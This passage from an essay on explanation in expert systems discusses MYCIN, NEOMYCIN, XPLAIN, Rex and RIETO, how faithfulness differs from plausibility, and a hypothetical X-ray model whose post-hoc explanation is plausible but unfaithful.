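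But a familiar general idea can also make a bad rule look reasonable. If an expert had entered the wrong organisms in the leukopenia rule, the reader would still see a low white count, weakened defences and an infection, and she might look no further. The error would be in the claim about which organisms take advantage of weak defences. Clancey calls "compromised host" a label for a causal pattern that doctors understand poorly. An operator who wants to check a conclusion needs the steps connecting the general idea to her patient more than she needs the idea itself.

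### Why this question, and why now

In one GUIDON session, a student suggests *Neisseria meningitidis* as the cause of meningitis, citing the patient's age, 34. GUIDON answers that the age is not evidence for this organism. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, calls the exchange pivotal because MYCIN had a rule linking ages 15 to 55 to *Neisseria*. The program had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion from the rule, and GUIDON treated a reasonable idea as a mistake.

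GUIDON could not simply have accepted age as evidence wherever it appears in a rule. Rule 535 applies when:

1. the patient has meningitis,
2. there is only circumstantial evidence,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

MYCIN then suggests *Diplococcus pneumoniae* or *E. coli*. Only the last condition, that the patient is an alcoholic, is a reason to suspect these organisms. The program checks the patient's age so that it won't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. The first three conditions set the context, and their order also contains a plan to establish meningitis first, then determine whether it is bacterial, and then look for the organism. MYCIN follows this plan but has no record that it is one, so it can't explain to a doctor why it established meningitis first.

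By contrast, nobody planned the order of the rules. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal by number, and the numbers follow the order in which people added the rules. In one consultation it asks about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. There is no medical reason for alcoholism to come before burns. A doctor watching the screen therefore cannot tell when the order of MYCIN's questions reflects an expert's judgement and when it is arbitrary.

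Clancey and Letsinger therefore reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, that keeps the plan for making a diagnosis separate from the medical facts. The plan consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and metarules, which are rules about what to do next. Under one metarule, if two diagnoses under consideration differ in some feature of the disease process, such as its duration or location, the program asks a question that helps tell them apart. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reports 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine.

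This allows NEOMYCIN to give a strategy explanation, which explains why the program pursues one question or hypothesis before another. Hasling and colleagues show a consultation about a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When the doctor uses WHY on a question about fever, the reply is that the program is checking whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When the doctor uses WHY on a later question about recent hospital stays, the reply is that the program is rounding out its information by looking at her medical history in general. MYCIN could not have given the second reply, because its questions served only to settle the condition of a particular rule. The doctor can also use HOW to list the steps the program has taken on a task, what it is doing now and what it will do next.

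These explanations still replay what the program did. NEOMYCIN records each task it begins and each metarule that succeeds, along with the hypothesis involved, and inserts those details into general phrases. It can explain the order of its questions because choosing the next question is now a step that it records, whereas in MYCIN the order was a side effect of how people had typed in the rules.

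The new layer also has gaps. The program applies a metarule for common causes of a disease before one for unusual causes. This order is deliberate, but the program cannot explain it. Hasling and colleagues list the ordering of metarules and their justifications as future work. They also report that in trials, users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy, but they give no details of the trials.

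Strategy explanations help an operator most when the program has failed to consider something. MYCIN's rules covered very few infections, and its user had already suspected meningitis and ordered the spinal fluid test. If a patient's headache and fever came from some other disease, the doctor could keep typing WHY and get accurate answers about meningitis. NEOMYCIN can show the doctor the list of diagnoses it is considering, which can include problems other than infections. If the disease she has in mind is missing, she has a good reason to distrust the conclusion.

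### Does a useful explanation have to be true?

Two cases in Clancey's own evidence challenge the view that a useful explanation must be true. In the first, he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, and the physicians very often could not. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey attributes this to the fact that the steps between evidence and conclusion stay the same from case to case. Tetracycline settles in the bones of every young child, so a doctor gains nothing by thinking it through each time.

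If experts can be right without being able to say why, then an operator can sometimes reasonably accept advice without a justification, for instance when the system has a long record of success on similar patients. An explanation can also be true about the drug without being true about how the decision was made. A doctor who refuses tetracycline out of habit and then looks up its effect on teeth can give a justification of this kind. MYCIN's replays can have the opposite fault, since they correctly report that the system used a rule even when the rule is medically wrong. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how correctly an explanation describes what caused the output. An operator needs faithfulness to trace a mistyped laboratory result, but she needs the truth about tetracycline to decide whether a seriously ill child should get it.

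Experts pressed to justify a rule they can't explain may invent a plausible reason, and a program that stored it would print it in the same way as a well-established mechanism. It would be safer to label the rule an unexplained correlation, even if readers found that less satisfying.

Experts usually do without causal knowledge, but Clancey notes that they return to it when a finding is very unusual and when they want to check that a finished diagnosis fits together. For example, a doctor who finds a mouth bacterium in a patient's heart will ask how it got there, and whether the patient has had dental work recently. An operator who receives a finished conclusion from a program is in the same position as an expert checking a diagnosis, which is a reason to give operators causal knowledge too.

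The second awkward case is the saying "bacteria eating glucose", which teachers have long used to help medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis rather than the viral or fungal kind. Clancey reports that biological research has discredited this as an explanation, yet it remains a useful memory aid because the association between low glucose and bacterial meningitis holds.

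This is a counterexample if a "useful" explanation is one that helps people remember a correct rule, but a much weaker one if the explanation must help them decide when to set the rule aside. The tetracycline story helps with that decision because it identifies what would make the rule stop mattering. A doctor who tried to use the glucose story in the same way might expect the glucose level to recover as soon as an antibiotic had killed the bacteria. She might be right, but the story would give her no good reason to think so. The story also sounds equally convincing whenever glucose is low, even if the patient does not have bacterial meningitis, so in the terms of the earlier arithmetic it would tend to raise *a* and *b* together.

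A false explanation can help someone follow a good rule in ordinary cases, but to recognise the exceptions, an operator needs a true explanation of what the rule depends on. It doesn't have to be complete. Knowing that tetracycline discolours children's teeth is enough for the doctor's decision, without any chemistry.

By 1993 Clancey had become more sceptical about justifications. He had originally thought of them as objective records of why a rule is correct, but he now held that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He wanted a justification to record what had gone wrong when the previous version of the rule was used. Circumstances affect which facts matter, as the child with the dangerous infection shows, but not whether the drug discolours teeth. Clancey also wrote that, if he could start again, he would first give MYCIN itself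 to the medical students. After showing them cases it could solve, he would challenge them to find patients in the clinic whose cases it could not solve and to explain why it failed.

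## Explanations generated from a model of the domain

Clancey looked for the medical facts behind MYCIN's rules after other people had written the rules without including those facts. At about the same time, Swartout tried to keep such facts from being lost. He built XPLAIN, a system that writes an advice program from a description of the medical domain and records how it derived the program. When a doctor asks why the advice program does something, XPLAIN uses that record to answer.

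### What the old advisor could report

Swartout developed XPLAIN using the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens the heartbeat and steadies some irregular rhythms, but an effective dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. The advisor therefore lowered the initial dose for patients with conditions that made poisoning more likely, then adjusted it based on the reported effects of the drug.

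The program could translate its code and the record of its steps into English. In one replay that Swartout reproduces, the doctor has reported that the patient has myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. The program lists what it did next:

1. It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
2. It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions".
3. It set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67.
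4. It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

Three of these steps only update lists. The doctor has to infer from the remaining step that the program is about to cut the dose, and she can't find out why thyroid disease calls for less digitalis.

The answers to "why?" had the same gap. When a doctor asked why the program wanted the patient's calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The answer left out the effect of calcium on the heart because that was not in the code. Swartout compares the code to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

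The programmers could have stored a paragraph of explanation with each step. That text could go out of date, and Swartout objects that the programmer would have to foresee every question. The program also couldn't do anything with the text except print it, so it couldn't, for example, detect that calcium and potassium matter for the same reason.

### The five parts of XPLAIN

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system with five parts. The domain model contains facts about the field, mostly about what causes what. The domain principles are general methods, such as how to allow for a drug's toxic effects. The writer is an automatic programmer that combines the two into a working program. It starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and splits it into more and more specific goals until it reaches operations that don't need to be broken down further, such as multiplying two numbers. The resulting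 tree of goals is called the refinement structure, and its lowest level is the finished program. The English generator answers the doctor's questions using this tree and the step the program has reached.

The writer finishes its work before any doctor uses the program. During a consultation only the finished program and the generator run.

Swartout compares the model and the principles to the two halves of medical school. Students spend two years learning facts in class, then two more learning procedures by watching experienced doctors. The domain model resembles the first two years. It includes the fact that too much digitalis can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, but not what to do about it.

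### From low potassium to a smaller dose

This is the part of the causal model that matters for the example:

```
more digitalis  ──┐
low potassium   ──┼──→ more automaticity ──→ ventricular fibrillation
high calcium    ──┘
```

Automaticity is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. If several parts set the pace at once, the heart may go into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. The model marks this outcome as dangerous.

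The principle for anticipating drug toxicity has three parts:

```
Goal:       anticipate drug toxicity
Rationale:  a finding causes a dangerous change, and
            more of the drug causes the same change
Method:     if the finding exists, reduce the dose;
            otherwise keep the dose
```

When the writer reaches the goal "anticipate digitalis toxicity", it looks for a principle with a matching goal and finds this one, with "drug" now standing for digitalis. It then searches the causal model for anything that fits the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both fit because, like more digitalis, they can lead to ventricular fibrillation. A high digitalis level would also fit, so the principle includes a test that excludes the drug itself. Another test stops a finding from matching twice if it causes more than one danger.

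The writer copies the method once for each match. One copy reduces the digitalis dose if potassium is low, and the other reduces it if calcium is high. The copies become new goals, and the writer still has to work out how the program will determine whether potassium is low and how it will reduce a dose.

A patient with both problems might need one reduction or two, and the copies don't specify which. The writer makes handling this case a separate goal and finds a principle for running the checks one after the other, with the dose from the first passed to the second. This principle applies only if neither finding causes the other, since the program would otherwise reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. Having both findings must also be worse than having one, according to the model. Each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could produce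 a negative dose.

In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium is 13 and the threshold is 11. The program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. If low potassium had the same factor, a patient with both would get 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Now suppose the program asks for the potassium level and the doctor types "why?". The generator assembles the answer from pieces that the writer left behind:

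| What the doctor reads, in substance | Where the generator finds it |
| --- | --- |
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. | The goal above the current step in the tree |
| Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. More digitalis also increases automaticity. | The principle's rationale, with the matched facts filled in |
| So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose. | The copy of the method for potassium |

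The program's next question is about calcium. If the doctor types "why?" again, she gets a shorter answer. It says that high calcium also increases automaticity, so the program reduces the dose, as it does for low potassium. The generator keeps track of what it has already explained, and it can compare the two because both checks came from the same principle.

The old advisor answered this question by showing the doctor where the program was in its procedure. The new answer explains what calcium does to the heart, why that matters for a patient on digitalis, and what the program will do about it. Swartout had to supply this kind of reason himself in the 1979 trials, when a user asked about a temporary reduction.

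The doctor can also ask how the program anticipates toxicity in general. The old advisor listed six sensitivity checks and a final calculation, without explaining what the six had in common. XPLAIN can explain that the program looks for findings that cause a dangerous change that digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose if it finds one. XPLAIN then names the findings the program considers, which are high calcium, low potassium and disease of the heart muscle. The list doesn't include low blood oxygen, which the old advisor also checked for, so a doctor whose patient is short of oxygen can see that the program has not allowed for it.

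### Why the justification fits the program

A programmer could have typed the sentence about automaticity into the old advisor. It would have been medically correct, but nothing would have connected it to the code. In XPLAIN, the writer adds the potassium check because it finds low potassium in the causal model, and the generator explains the check by printing that same match. If a developer deletes the arrow from low potassium to automaticity and runs the writer again, both the check and the sentence about it disappear.

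XPLAIN's justifications are therefore also a kind of replay. They describe how the writer built the program, whereas MYCIN's answers described how the program ran. They have some of a replay's faithfulness and also include the medical content that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. Swartout credits the improvement mainly to the refinement structure. He notes that his new explanation routines differ little from the old ones, so the gain did not come from better English.

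XPLAIN cannot justify the program's numbers. The arrows in the causal model have no strengths, so when the program needs a number, XPLAIN asks the developer for it. XPLAIN can explain why high calcium lowers the dose, but not why the reduction is a fifth rather than a tenth. It also cannot justify the weights of 4, 2 and 1 that the program gives to highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific signs of poisoning, though it can print the formula that uses them. If a number like these had produced the low dose goal that surprised a user in the trials, XPLAIN could have shown the user the number but not explained it.

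An operator considering changing the advice also needs to know how much the details matter. Swartout imagines the program recommending at 11 p.m. that the patient get no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg. Following this exactly means waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body so long that a few hours either way make little difference, and most doctors would give it earlier. He wanted the system to point this out, but XPLAIN could not.

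Deriving the program uncovered a medical error. When Swartout tried to derive the dose reduction for myxedema, it failed the writer's conditions because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema causes digitalis to build up by slowing its removal through the kidneys, rather than by making the heart more sensitive to it. The adjustment therefore belongs in the part of the program that calculates how fast digitalis leaves the body. The old advisor had replayed its 0.67 step accurately, but nothing in the replay showed that the step was based on a mistake.

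### Hiding the bookkeeping

The new program also has to keep lists and set variables. To leave these steps out of a doctor's explanations, developers label any step that exists only to make the program run. Swartout calls this label a viewpoint. For each audience, the generator has a list of viewpoints to leave out. Developers label a step once, in the general method of a principle, and the automatic programmer includes the label in every copy it makes. Without the automatic programmer, developers would have to label each copy by hand.

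For example, the program asks whether the patient has paroxysmal atrial tachycardia with block, an abnormal heart rhythm. If a doctor asks why, the program answers that digitalis may cause this rhythm, which is a highly specific sign of digitalis poisoning. With the filter off, it answers that it sets a variable to 1 if the rhythm is present and to 0 if it is absent, which someone who maintains the program might want to know.

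Someone has to decide what counts as bookkeeping, and Swartout concedes that he got part of this wrong. XPLAIN can't explain the conditions that the writer checks before it combines two reductions, because he thought only programmers would care about them. But whether low potassium and high calcium together are worse than either alone is a medical question, and the answer determines the dose for a patient who has both.

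### Follow-up questions

When the doctor types "why?" a second time, XPLAIN moves up one level in the tree. After the answer about the abnormal rhythm, she would learn that the system is assessing digitalis toxicity and that one step is to assess the highly specific signs. This is the old kind of answer again, because the principle at that level has no rationale to fill in. She may instead have wanted to know what "highly specific" means, or why anyone believes this rhythm is such a specific sign.

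Swartout and his colleagues took up this problem in the Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris criticises earlier systems for giving one-shot explanations. These systems could present an explanation in only one way, so they had no alternative to offer a user who didn't understand it.

The project's main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion is to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` works only with simple variables, while `setf` can also store a value in other places, such as a position inside a list. An ordinary expert system would contain a rule to replace `setq` with `setf` to make a program easier to maintain. Paris and her colleagues instead entered what each command can do and the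 claim that replacing a command with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. The system derives the suggestion from this information and can explain that `setf` is the more general command.

The system can also use its domain model to define its terms. XPLAIN didn't address questions about the meaning of words, such as the one about "stable" kidney function in the 1979 trials. Paris expects that novices will need definitions to answer the system's questions properly, and that experts will want definitions so they can check whether the system uses a word as they do.

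A system also needs a record of the conversation to handle follow-up questions. The system in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) plans each explanation from a set of strategies and records what the explanation was meant to convey, which plan it used and what it assumed. It uses this record to work out what a vague "why?" refers to, and to elaborate when the user indicates that an explanation made no sense. The paper illustrates both with sample dialogues.

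It is still hard for a program to work out what a typed question refers to, since the user may be asking about the patient or about something in the previous answer. *Pointing* proposes that users point to the part of the explanation they want clarified. This avoids much of the language problem, but it works only if the system has a record of how it put that part together, which stored paragraphs would not provide.

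### Fitting the explanation to the reader

A causal chain can have more steps than a reader needs. Wallis and Shortliffe report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982) that users seldom typed a number after MYCIN's WHY command to get a longer or shorter answer. In their prototype, users rate their expertise from 1 to 10, and the program uses the rating to choose which steps to show.

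Each concept in the causal network has a complexity rating and an importance rating. The program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and a ceiling, which is normally two points above that expertise. If the user asks for more detail, the ceiling rises by another two points. The program also mentions any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise, and it always mentions the two ends of the chain.

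In their example, the user asks how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones:

| Concept in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical signal in cells) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | shown |
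| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | shown | shown |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | shown | shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown | shown |

A user at level 3 learns only that overactive glands raise blood calcium, which causes stones. A user at level 6 gets the steps involving bone and urine. High blood calcium is too simple for that user's range, but the explanation still includes it because it is important.

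Davis had shortened MYCIN's explanations according to how certain the expert was about each rule. These ratings come closer to what readers need, although the system's builders have to set them by hand. Shortening a chain can still remove information an operator needs. At level 3, the explanation omits that the stones form because of calcium in the urine. If the doctor's patient has normal urine calcium, the explanation probably doesn't apply, but she would have to ask for more detail to see that.

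The program also treats reasoning from causes differently from reasoning back from signs. In another example, it infers from bilirubin (a yellow pigment) in the fluid around a fetus that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. Asked why, it explains how the breakdown puts bilirubin in the fluid. It then warns that inferring the breakdown from the bilirubin is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid through an injury or an earlier needle test, which gives the doctor two things to check.

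The causal network can't supply the strength of such an inference. By Bayes' theorem,

P(causeᵢ | sign) = P(sign | causeᵢ) · P(causeᵢ) / Σⱼ P(sign | causeⱼ) · P(causeⱼ)

where the sum covers all possible causes. Suppose blood breakdown produced bilirubin in 95% of cases and the mother's blood did so in 50%, but the second was four times as common. If these were the only causes and never occurred together, the chance that the sign came from blood breakdown would be 0.95 / (0.95 + 4 × 0.5), or about 32%. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that doctors usually don't have the frequencies this needs. They prefer to ask the expert for the strength directly, so here too a person supplies the number.

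Swartout considered giving explanations so simplified that they were strictly false. An early Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version cut it more the lower the potassium was. He suggested that the system could describe the simpler version first and then correct it. This may be good teaching, but a doctor who stopped reading before the correction would expect the fixed cut for a patient with slightly low potassium, and might mistake the program's smaller cut for an error.

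### Cost, errors and missing models

Swartout first thought automatic programming was too hard for this purpose, so he planned to write the records of the program's development by hand. As he worked, he concluded that the difficult part was representing the medical knowledge. An explanation based on real understanding of the program needs that knowledge anyway, and once it exists, writing the program takes little more effort. He applies the same argument to a system that would analyse an existing program and reconstruct the reasons for it. Such a system would need knowledge of the same size and scope, and it might find several possible reasons for the same piece of code.

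Swartout's reply shows that the writer adds little work once the knowledge exists, but not that the knowledge is easy to produce. XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the Digitalis Advisor, with a causal model that covered three sensitivities. It still lacked routines for judging whether the patient was improving, adjusting the dose in response, and calculating how fast the drug leaves the body. Swartout also set aside several known problems of automatic programming, including choosing between implementations and recovering from dead ends. In 1981 he called his view a conjecture. Developers can still write difficult parts by hand, but XPLAIN can only translate those parts into English, as the old advisor did.

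A mistake in the domain model is more dangerous for the operator. Suppose a developer enters low calcium where the model should have high calcium. The writer would then produce a program that cuts the dose for patients with low calcium, and the generator would explain that low calcium increases automaticity. The justification would match the program, but both would be wrong. The writer's checks might not catch the mistake, since they rely on the same model.

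The explanation at least states the mistake as a medical claim, which a doctor can recognise as false. The old advisor's explanation would have been only that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium. Paris makes a similar point about `setq` and `setf`. Some users will disagree that the replacement makes a program easier to maintain, and she argues that the reason is critical for them because it shows why the system made the recommendation, so they can reject it on its merits. But this protects only operators who know enough to disagree. A doctor who has forgotten which way calcium acts would probably find the false explanation as convincing as the true one, and would accept wrong doses just as readily. The myxedema error was found by a developer, not by a doctor using the program.

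Some fields have no agreed causal model from which to derive a program, and medicine often lacks one for part of a problem. Wallis and Shortliffe conclude that causal knowledge is useful but not sufficient for solving problems in most medical domains. When a rule rests only on an observed association, their program reports that the cause is unknown and gives the strength of the association.

A domain model can also contain facts that are not causal. XPLAIN's list of highly specific signs of digitalis poisoning follows a classification used by the cardiologists whom Swartout's group consulted, and the Program Enhancement Advisor relies on definitions. Explanations based on these facts appeal to expert judgement or to the meaning of a word. Where experts disagree, the developers have to choose a side before the automatic writer can produce a program. The doctor then reads their choice as a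 plain fact unless they also record the dispute.

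## Explanations built separately from the system's reasoning

XPLAIN could justify only programs it had written itself, so it didn't help people who already had an expert system with no domain model behind its rules. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) had a separate process compose the explanation after the expert system reached its conclusion. They believed that a replay of the system's reasoning suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it.

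### The line of reasoning and the line of explanation

The line of reasoning is the series of steps an expert system takes from the data to its conclusion, and the line of explanation is the series of steps given to the reader. In a replay, the line of explanation is the line of reasoning with some steps left out or reworded. Wick and Thompson let the line of explanation use different steps and draw on knowledge that the expert system never had. A separate process builds this reconstructed explanation after the expert system has produced its output.

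*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes Rex, a prototype that builds explanations separately from an expert system's reasoning and leaves the system unchanged. The expert system passes on clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects the ones the explanation should take into account. An explanation module then searches its own knowledge of the field for concepts that justify those clues, and another module puts the result into words. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues) describes the result as a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion.

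Suppose someone attached an explainer like this to MYCIN. It could fill in the steps that Clancey found missing from the leukopenia rule, without anyone touching the rule itself:

```
line of reasoning
   white cell count 1.8 → leukopenia rule → E. coli

line of explanation
   white cell count 1.8 → too few white cells → weakened defences
      → infection by bacteria that normally live in the body → E. coli
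```

Rex explained conclusions that the expert system had already drawn, so its explanations had to start from the same data and reach the same conclusion. Kühn and Birk (1993) report in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* that Rex could follow the system's recorded steps more or less closely, depending on the audience. An engineer looking for a faulty rule would want an explanation that follows those steps closely.

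Even the clues that pass the filter determine only some of the steps in the explanation. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) describes reconstruction as finding "plausible connections" between the observed parts of the system's reasoning, and the system need not have made those connections itself. He also suggests that an explanation could present a simpler strategy if the system's own is too complicated for its users.

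### Why compose the explanation afresh?

The case for reconstruction begins with the claim that a program needs its knowledge in a form that produces answers efficiently, while a reader needs it in a form that makes sense. Barzilay and colleagues give an example from the Security Assistant, an expert system that recommends defences for computer systems. When the program records that a defence prevents some kind of damage, it links five things: the defence, where it is installed, the damage, the places where it prevents that damage, and any other damage that would cancel its effect. In the model used for explanations, the same relation links only the defence and the damage. MYCIN's table lookups and its escape from an endless loop also support the claim, since the program needed both but neither was useful to a doctor.

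The argument also relies on how people explain things. Wick points out that experts often can't remember in detail how they solved a problem, and when asked, they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Lacave and Díez add that people leave out steps and add arguments that played no part in reaching the solution. Clancey's physicians, who followed rules they struggled to justify, fit this description.

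The premise that experts build their explanations separately from their reasoning is well supported, but it is a weaker reason to design systems that do the same. Wick says only that this freedom may partly explain the quality of human explanations. It may also explain some of their faults. A doctor who gives a textbook reason for something she did out of habit, for example, hides the fact that she didn't consider the particular patient.

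The conclusion is that a system should compose its explanation anew. The premises support this well if it means only that the explanation should have its own order, vocabulary and level of detail. They don't support letting the explanation give reasons other than those that produced the output. XPLAIN's explanations also differed from the running program, but each came from the record of how the program was written. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) draws the same contrast between Rex and XPLAIN's successor, in which the expert system and its explanations came, in a sense, from one specification.

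Another option is to make the reasoning itself easier to explain. Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, in *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation*, did this with PATHFINDER, a system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. Its strategy was to optimise information, which generally means asking next about whatever finding should reduce the uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty over a set of diseases *D* is the entropy

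H(D) = −Σ P(d) · log₂ P(d)

and the expected value of a finding *F* is the average drop in entropy after learning it:

H(D) − Σ P(f) · H(D | F = f)

A question can score well on this measure even if a doctor would see no reason to ask it. Suppose four diseases are equally likely, of which A and B are benign and C and D are malignant. One finding separates A and C from B and D with certainty, so it provides 1 bit of information. Another separates benign from malignant but is wrong one time in ten, so it provides about 0.53 bits. The program would select the question about the first finding. The only explanation it could give the doctor is that the finding splits the diseases into two equally likely groups, and the diseases within each group may have nothing in common medically.

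PATHFINDER's designers used a hierarchy of problem-solving steps to keep this strategy simple enough to explain. If the hierarchy follows distinctions that pathologists already make, the program can first work on whether the disease is benign or malignant and give that as its reason for a question. In the imaginary case, it would then ask about the finding worth 0.53 bits and need more questions to reach the same certainty. Rex avoids this loss of efficiency because it does not change the system's reasoning. But the reason PATHFINDER gives a doctor, that it is trying to separate benign from malignant diseases, describes what the program is actually doing.

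Barzilay and colleagues tried to keep this advantage without redesigning the expert system. They say developers have been reluctant to adopt frameworks like XPLAIN's successor, which require an abstract description of the field before anyone can write a rule. Rex, on the other hand, has to repeat much of the expert system's work to find its causal chains. In the Security Assistant, an engineer designs a second model of the field just for explanations, and the expert system fills it in while it reasons.

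The program can then explain, for instance, that a site needs certain security measures because they prevent illegal local logins. An intruder who logged in illegally could access a data file and modify it directly, replacing real data with false data. The wording and choice of facts are new, but the facts themselves come from the run that produced the recommendation.

Justifying the more radical kind of reconstruction requires a further premise, that operators care whether an output is good and not how the system arrived at it. Kühn and Birk state this premise explicitly. They accept that engineers need a replay to verify that a system works properly, but they think that end users mainly want to know why the solution is adequate and that it may be best to ignore the system's steps completely when explaining the solution to them.

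### An explainer that can disagree

Kühn and Birk's own system, RIETO, explains plans for a lathe, a machine that shapes metal by turning it against a cutting tool. A plan lists the cuts in order, with the tool, speed and other settings for each. RIETO receives the workpiece description, the finished plan and the knowledge base, but no record of how the planner used that knowledge. It can therefore explain a human expert's plan just as well as one from the planning program, but it has no HOW command.

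In the sample session, the user asks why a cutting tip has size 15. RIETO answers that cuts with a medium chip section (the cross-section of the metal being removed) should use a square tip of that size. The user can then ask why this recommendation holds and where it comes from, and learn that its source is a basic textbook on lathe work.

To find such an answer, RIETO looks for recommendations about the setting whose conditions fit the workpiece. From those that agree with the plan, it picks the most specific. If none of the applicable recommendations agree with the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the setting and lists the ones that point to a different setting.

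Kühn and Birk give the example of a recommendation that the cutting speed for cast iron should stay below 600. RIETO can cite this to support a planner's choice of 500, but if the planner chose 800 and nothing else in the knowledge base favours that speed, RIETO will report that it can't justify the choice.

But if another recommendation does favour 800, a user who asks "Why?" will see the argument for 800 and not the warning about cast iron, because RIETO has already discarded everything that disagrees with the plan. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that this step introduces a bias towards the given solution. To see both sides, the user has to ask "Why not 500?", which brings up the arguments for each speed, or request everything the system knows about choosing a speed for this job. An operator who already doubts the setting will probably do so, but an operator who has no doubts needs the warning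 most and will see only an argument supporting the setting.

Kühn and Birk also ask whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user. They compare three solutions: the one that would work best in practice, the one the planner chose, and the one the explainer finds the strongest arguments for. They say the distance between the explainer's solution and the planner's matters little to the user, as long as both are close to the best one. They also expect the explainer's solution to be closer to the best one than the planner's, because the explainer can apply all the relevant knowledge to one setting, while the planner may have had to ignore some of it to finish a plan.

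Kühn and Birk don't test this expectation, though it is reasonable. Both programs use the same knowledge base, so, as with XPLAIN, a single mistake in it can produce both a bad output and the argument for that output. If the explainer does find better settings, it would make sense to let it change the plan before the operator sees it. Wick similarly suggests that trying to justify a system's learned rules could reveal exceptions the system missed when it learned them, and that the system could then revise its reasoning.

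### Faithfulness and plausibility

The main objection to reconstruction is that an explanation with no connection to the system's reasoning can't reveal errors in that reasoning. Suppose a programming error makes MYCIN conclude *E. coli* for every patient over 60, and one of these patients has a low white cell count. A replay of MYCIN's reasoning would print the rule about age, and the doctor would see that it makes no sense. An explainer only loosely tied to that reasoning would start from the white cell count and the conclusion, find a chain of inference linking them, and print a medically sound explanation. If the explainer also had to account for the patient's age, it would fail to connect age with *E. coli*, and that failure could expose the error.

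Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity first among their requirements. They hold that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, and that it must come directly from the knowledge the system used to solve the problem. RIETO draws on the same recommendations as the planner but may cite one that the planner never used, so a shared knowledge base is not enough to ensure fidelity.

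Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the output, while plausibility is how right the explanation seems to its reader. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers, but readers can't judge faithfulness because they can't see what caused the output. Testing faithfulness requires examining the system, for example by changing the factor the explanation cites and checking whether the output changes too.

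Faithfulness and plausibility both come in degrees. If a program relied on a patient's age and a blood test, an explanation that mentions only the blood test is partly faithful. Plausibility also depends on the reader, so an explanation that satisfies a medical student may seem wrong to a specialist.

Reconstruction makes it easier to produce plausible explanations, since the explainer can choose whatever the reader will understand. But it removes the usual reason to expect a plausible explanation to be faithful. Expert-system researchers could at least read the rules and compare them with the explanation, which is much harder with a learned model.

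### A label in the corner of an X-ray

A hypothetical learned model reads chest X-rays and outputs either "pneumonia" or "clear". One of the hospitals that supplied its training images treats the sickest patients and prints its name in the corner of each X-ray. The model has learned to rely entirely on that name, so it outputs "pneumonia" when the name is there and "clear" when it isn't. A separate explainer receives the X-ray and the diagnosis, searches the lungs for something that fits, and marks a shadow that is really there but had no effect on the model's output.

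The output stays the same if an engineer covers the shadow on the lung, but changes if she covers the hospital's name. The explanation is therefore completely unfaithful, yet doctors would find it very plausible because they would look for a shadow themselves.

Suppose the patient has pneumonia and the shadow is part of it. The doctor looks at the area the explainer highlights, recognises the signs and starts treatment. She has learned something true about the patient, and if she had overlooked the shadow, the explanation has improved his care. But she has probably also come to believe, wrongly, that the model can read lungs.

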